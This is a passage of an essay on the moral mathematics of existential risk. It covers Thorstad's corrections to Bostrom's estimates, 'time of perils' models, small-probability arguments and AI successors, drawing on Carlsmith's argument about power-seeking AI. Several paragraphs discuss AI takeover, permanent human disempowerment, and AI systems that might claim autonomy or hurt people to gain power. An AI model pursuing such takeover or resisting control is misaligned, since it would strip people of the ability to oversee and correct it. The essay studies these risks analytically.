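Value could grow with the cube of time if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume they occupied would grow at that rate. Thorstad doubts that people would keep expanding for that long. Even if they did, the gain at a 20% risk would be only about 60 centuries' worth of value, because humanity would probably die out before reaching the later, more valuable centuries. The result is very different at a 0.2% risk, so most of the disagreement is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

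### Three corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad developed these criticisms in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all of them. Over n centuries, the cumulative risk is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ gains 10⁸ lives only if it reduces the cumulative risk over a billion years. If the risk per century is constant, it must be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long. If this century's risk is 20%, the risk per century would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries. People today have little control over most of that period.

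The second mistake is to consider one danger while ignoring the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, the programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If, in addition, the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

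The same correction applies to AI. Suppose that AI accounts for 5 percentage points of a 20% risk per century. Eliminating the AI risk for this century alone raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 85%, which is worth 0.25v. Eliminating it permanently lowers the risk in every century to 15% and raises the expected value of the future from 4v to about 5.7v. A permanent solution would then be worth less than two centuries of human life, because something else would probably end humanity soon.

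The third mistake is to treat the number of people a place could support as the number who will live there. The world's birth rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries have long been below the rate of about two needed to keep a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. At a rate of 1.8, the total is about 30 billion.

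Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preference for large families. He also doubts that technology will make people want more children, since washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to distrust 10¹⁶ as a forecast. But a projection that holds one birth rate fixed for many centuries is also very uncertain, and a small, lasting rise in that rate could make the eventual population far larger.

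Even if humanity settles space, the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how settlers behave. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled settlers who spread at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending $1 million to make humanity's survival more likely does more good than spending it on global health, provided that the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they move on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk must be below about 0.145% a century.

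Birth rates and overcrowding on planets may not matter for Bostrom's largest estimate, because people could program digital minds to multiply. Thorstad points out that such minds might fill the available space much more fully than humans would.

The next table shows how much the expected loss depends on the future that analysts assume. Each row uses Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate and the assumption that the catastrophe prevents all later lives.

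| Assumed future | Lives lost if catastrophe happens | Expected loss in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates stay low | About 25 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 20% risk per century, ten billion lives in each | 50 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 1% risk per century, ten billion lives in each | 1 trillion | 51 billion |
| Humans on Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 510 trillion |
| Minds running on computers (Bostrom) | 10⁵² | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

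### If the danger passes

The assumption that risk stays constant is the most questionable part of Thorstad's model. Many people who think the present century is very dangerous also expect later ones to be much safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they first gain the technology to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control it survive. On this view, a catastrophe now would prevent a long and fairly safe future.

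To model this, Thorstad gives the risk r to the first N centuries, including this one, and a lower risk s to every century after that. A safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part is at most v. The second can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is low. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut when r is 20%.

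| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The last column is so low because, at a 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries. In the first column, reducing the later risk tenfold makes the gain about ten times larger, so an analyst can reach almost any figure by assuming a small enough later risk.

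Thorstad accepts that a short period of danger could justify an astronomical estimate, but he doubts the reasons people give for expecting the danger to be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, which Thorstad finds too vague to support a risk thousands of times lower. He also considers whether a more united world might lower the risk. If a government's reason to prevent extinction grows in proportion to the number of people it represents, a world government would have only 20 times as much reason as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as much as China or India, which each have more than 15%.

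Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, argues on economic grounds that risk should fall as people become richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available. His main objection is that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while the danger from AI comes from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. And the model describes what societies ought to spend, which may be far more than they do.

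Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk that worries pessimists. Thorstad questions whether a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent system that had taken control of Earth.

He leaves out the reason most relevant to AI, which is Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage other risks. He mentions it in a footnote but says the question is too large for the paper. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another commenter defended the omission and considered the hope of an AI that fixes everything severely unproven.

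The omission matters a lot for estimates of harm from AI. Losing control of advanced AI might be a danger humanity faces only once. If people survived it and had reliable AI systems that also guarded against pandemics and wars, later centuries could be very safe, and a takeover now would mean the loss of vastly more than 50 billion lives. If every new generation of systems could turn out to be misaligned, a constant risk would be a better assumption. Bostrom's suggestion also has a drawback, because a single entity strong enough to suppress every other danger would be very hard to correct if its objectives were wrong.

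### A small chance of a huge future

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that nobody has to prove that the danger will pass. It is enough to give the possibility a small credence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a catastrophe would cost 50 billion lives and gives a 1% chance to Bostrom's 10¹⁶. The average is:

(0.99 × 5 × 10¹⁰) + (0.01 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 10¹⁴ lives

More than 99.9% of this comes from the scenario with a 1% chance. Yetter-Chappell therefore argues that showing a long future to be unlikely doesn't make the expected loss small. A critic has to show that a long future is extremely unlikely.

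Thorstad answered in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He objects to assigning a probability such as 1% without giving evidence for it. He argues that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, and gives the example of a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed stories about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because countless such stories are possible and only one can be true.

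The safe future that produces the highest estimates also combines several claims: existential risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not think it obvious that the combination should be assigned a probability anywhere near 1%.

He adds that defenders cannot keep replying that a small credence is enough, first for a safe future, then for a huge population, and then for the moral theory that makes unborn people count. If the argument needs six independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is one in a trillion. A future of 10¹⁶ lives would then add only 10,000 lives to the expected total. But 10⁵² lives would still add 10⁴⁰, so this objection is much stronger against Bostrom's lowest estimate than against his highest.

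In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works and that his 1% was only an illustration. He found the carols far less believable than a fall in risk. He also pointed out that Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for such a fall "inconclusive", which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. He is right about the logic, but Thorstad is right that the logic doesn't determine the probability, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that probability. Human history gives hardly any evidence for choosing between 1% and one in a billion.

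Some philosophers think that very small probabilities should not determine a decision, however much is at stake. If expected value alone decided the matter, a person should let a billion people die for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰. Critics call this fanaticism. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but proposed thresholds vary widely. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the later mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

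The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that reducing the risk from AI does not depend on such tiny chances. They think that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks, since driving 500 miles carries about a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death. Thorstad answers that the chance of securing a vast future is much lower, because the claims about that future must also be true. Multiplying the 1-in-100,000 chance by a 1% credence in such a future gives 1 in 10 million. That is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds, but 200 million times higher than Monton's.

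None of these thresholds would rule out Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate. The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is much stronger against claims about what might happen in a billion years than against the claim that AI could disempower people this century. An analyst who ignores the distant future on these grounds still has to count the people alive now and their near descendants.

The argument also breaks down if the stakes are infinite. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value of the future infinite. If so, a 50% chance of losing that future and a 1% chance have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses doesn't help anyone choose between them. Thorstad doubts that humans could create infinite value, because they can reach only a finite part of the universe.

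### Successors

All these figures assume that disempowerment destroys the value of the future. That assumption is most clearly true if every human dies and nothing replaces them, which is how Thorstad models every existential catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment that people survive might be quite different. If AI systems kept a billion comfortable people on Earth for a billion years, that future would still contain all 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's lowest estimate. The loss would then depend on how much worse those lives were without control, and on what free people would have achieved.

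Future generations might also be AI systems. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species. He thinks it could be very desirable for humans to change into something else, and that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Under his definition, a world of thriving AI systems with no humans would not count as the extinction of humanity. It could still be what he calls flawed realisation, another kind of catastrophe in which a civilisation masters technology but its future is dismal and beyond repair.

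This matters most for the largest estimate. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives belong to minds running on computers, and a takeover by AI would not necessarily prevent such minds from existing. If the successors achieved a share q of the value that humanity would otherwise have achieved, the loss would be:

loss = (1 − q) × V

At q = 0.5, the loss is half as large, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. q would have to be 0.999995 to reduce a loss of 10¹⁶ lives to 50 billion. It could also be negative if the successors filled the universe with suffering.

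Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He doesn't believe the argument that highly intelligent systems would all arrive at similar, good objectives because some objectives are right and a sufficiently intelligent mind would see this and act on it. If people train a system to lose at chess, he writes, making it more intelligent will not lead it to try to win instead, or to reduce poverty.

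His example shows that a system can become better at pursuing a pointless goal without questioning it, but not that this usually happens. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that intelligence and good aims could be linked in practice even if any combination is possible in principle.

Carlsmith takes another reason for convergence more seriously, which is that intelligent agents might find cooperation useful and might even change their own objectives to become better partners. But the benefits of cooperation depend on who holds power, and systems much more powerful than humans might gain little from treating humans kindly. He adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent humans are not encouraging. He also mentions that AI successors might be conscious and happy, get what they want, or share some human values, but he does not estimate how likely any of these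 is.

The premise also depends on how people define the lost value. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith notes that if potential means the best future still open, a takeover might not count as a catastrophe, because powerful AI systems could always choose a wonderful future, however unlikely they were to do so. If potential means the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could count as a catastrophe. He leaves the problem open and invites readers to use their own definition.

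The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a 40% chance, instead of his 95%, to the premise that humans losing control would be an existential catastrophe. With his other credences, that would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from 5.1% to about 2.2%. That change is small next to the factor of 200,000 between a constant 20% risk and Bostrom's lowest estimate. But it affects how to interpret the estimate, because a forecaster can expect humans to lose control and still think the future might go well.

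AI systems might also have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Their happiness would then count towards the value of the future, and a takeover might do less harm than it seems. If they had no experiences, they could build a vast civilisation that benefits nobody. Carlsmith thinks people have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern. An analyst therefore can't know whether 10⁵² artificial minds would make up for the loss of humanity or add nothing.

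If AI systems have moral standing, some ways of preventing a takeover would also be harder to justify. Carlsmith warns that training, containing and using such systems carelessly could seriously harm them, and that they might have just claims to political rights and autonomy. An estimate that counts only the human losses from a takeover would leave out the harm people did to AI systems to stay in control. But a system can deserve good treatment and still be willing to hurt people to gain power. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice, and he wants people to make it deliberately, once they understand what they would be giving up.
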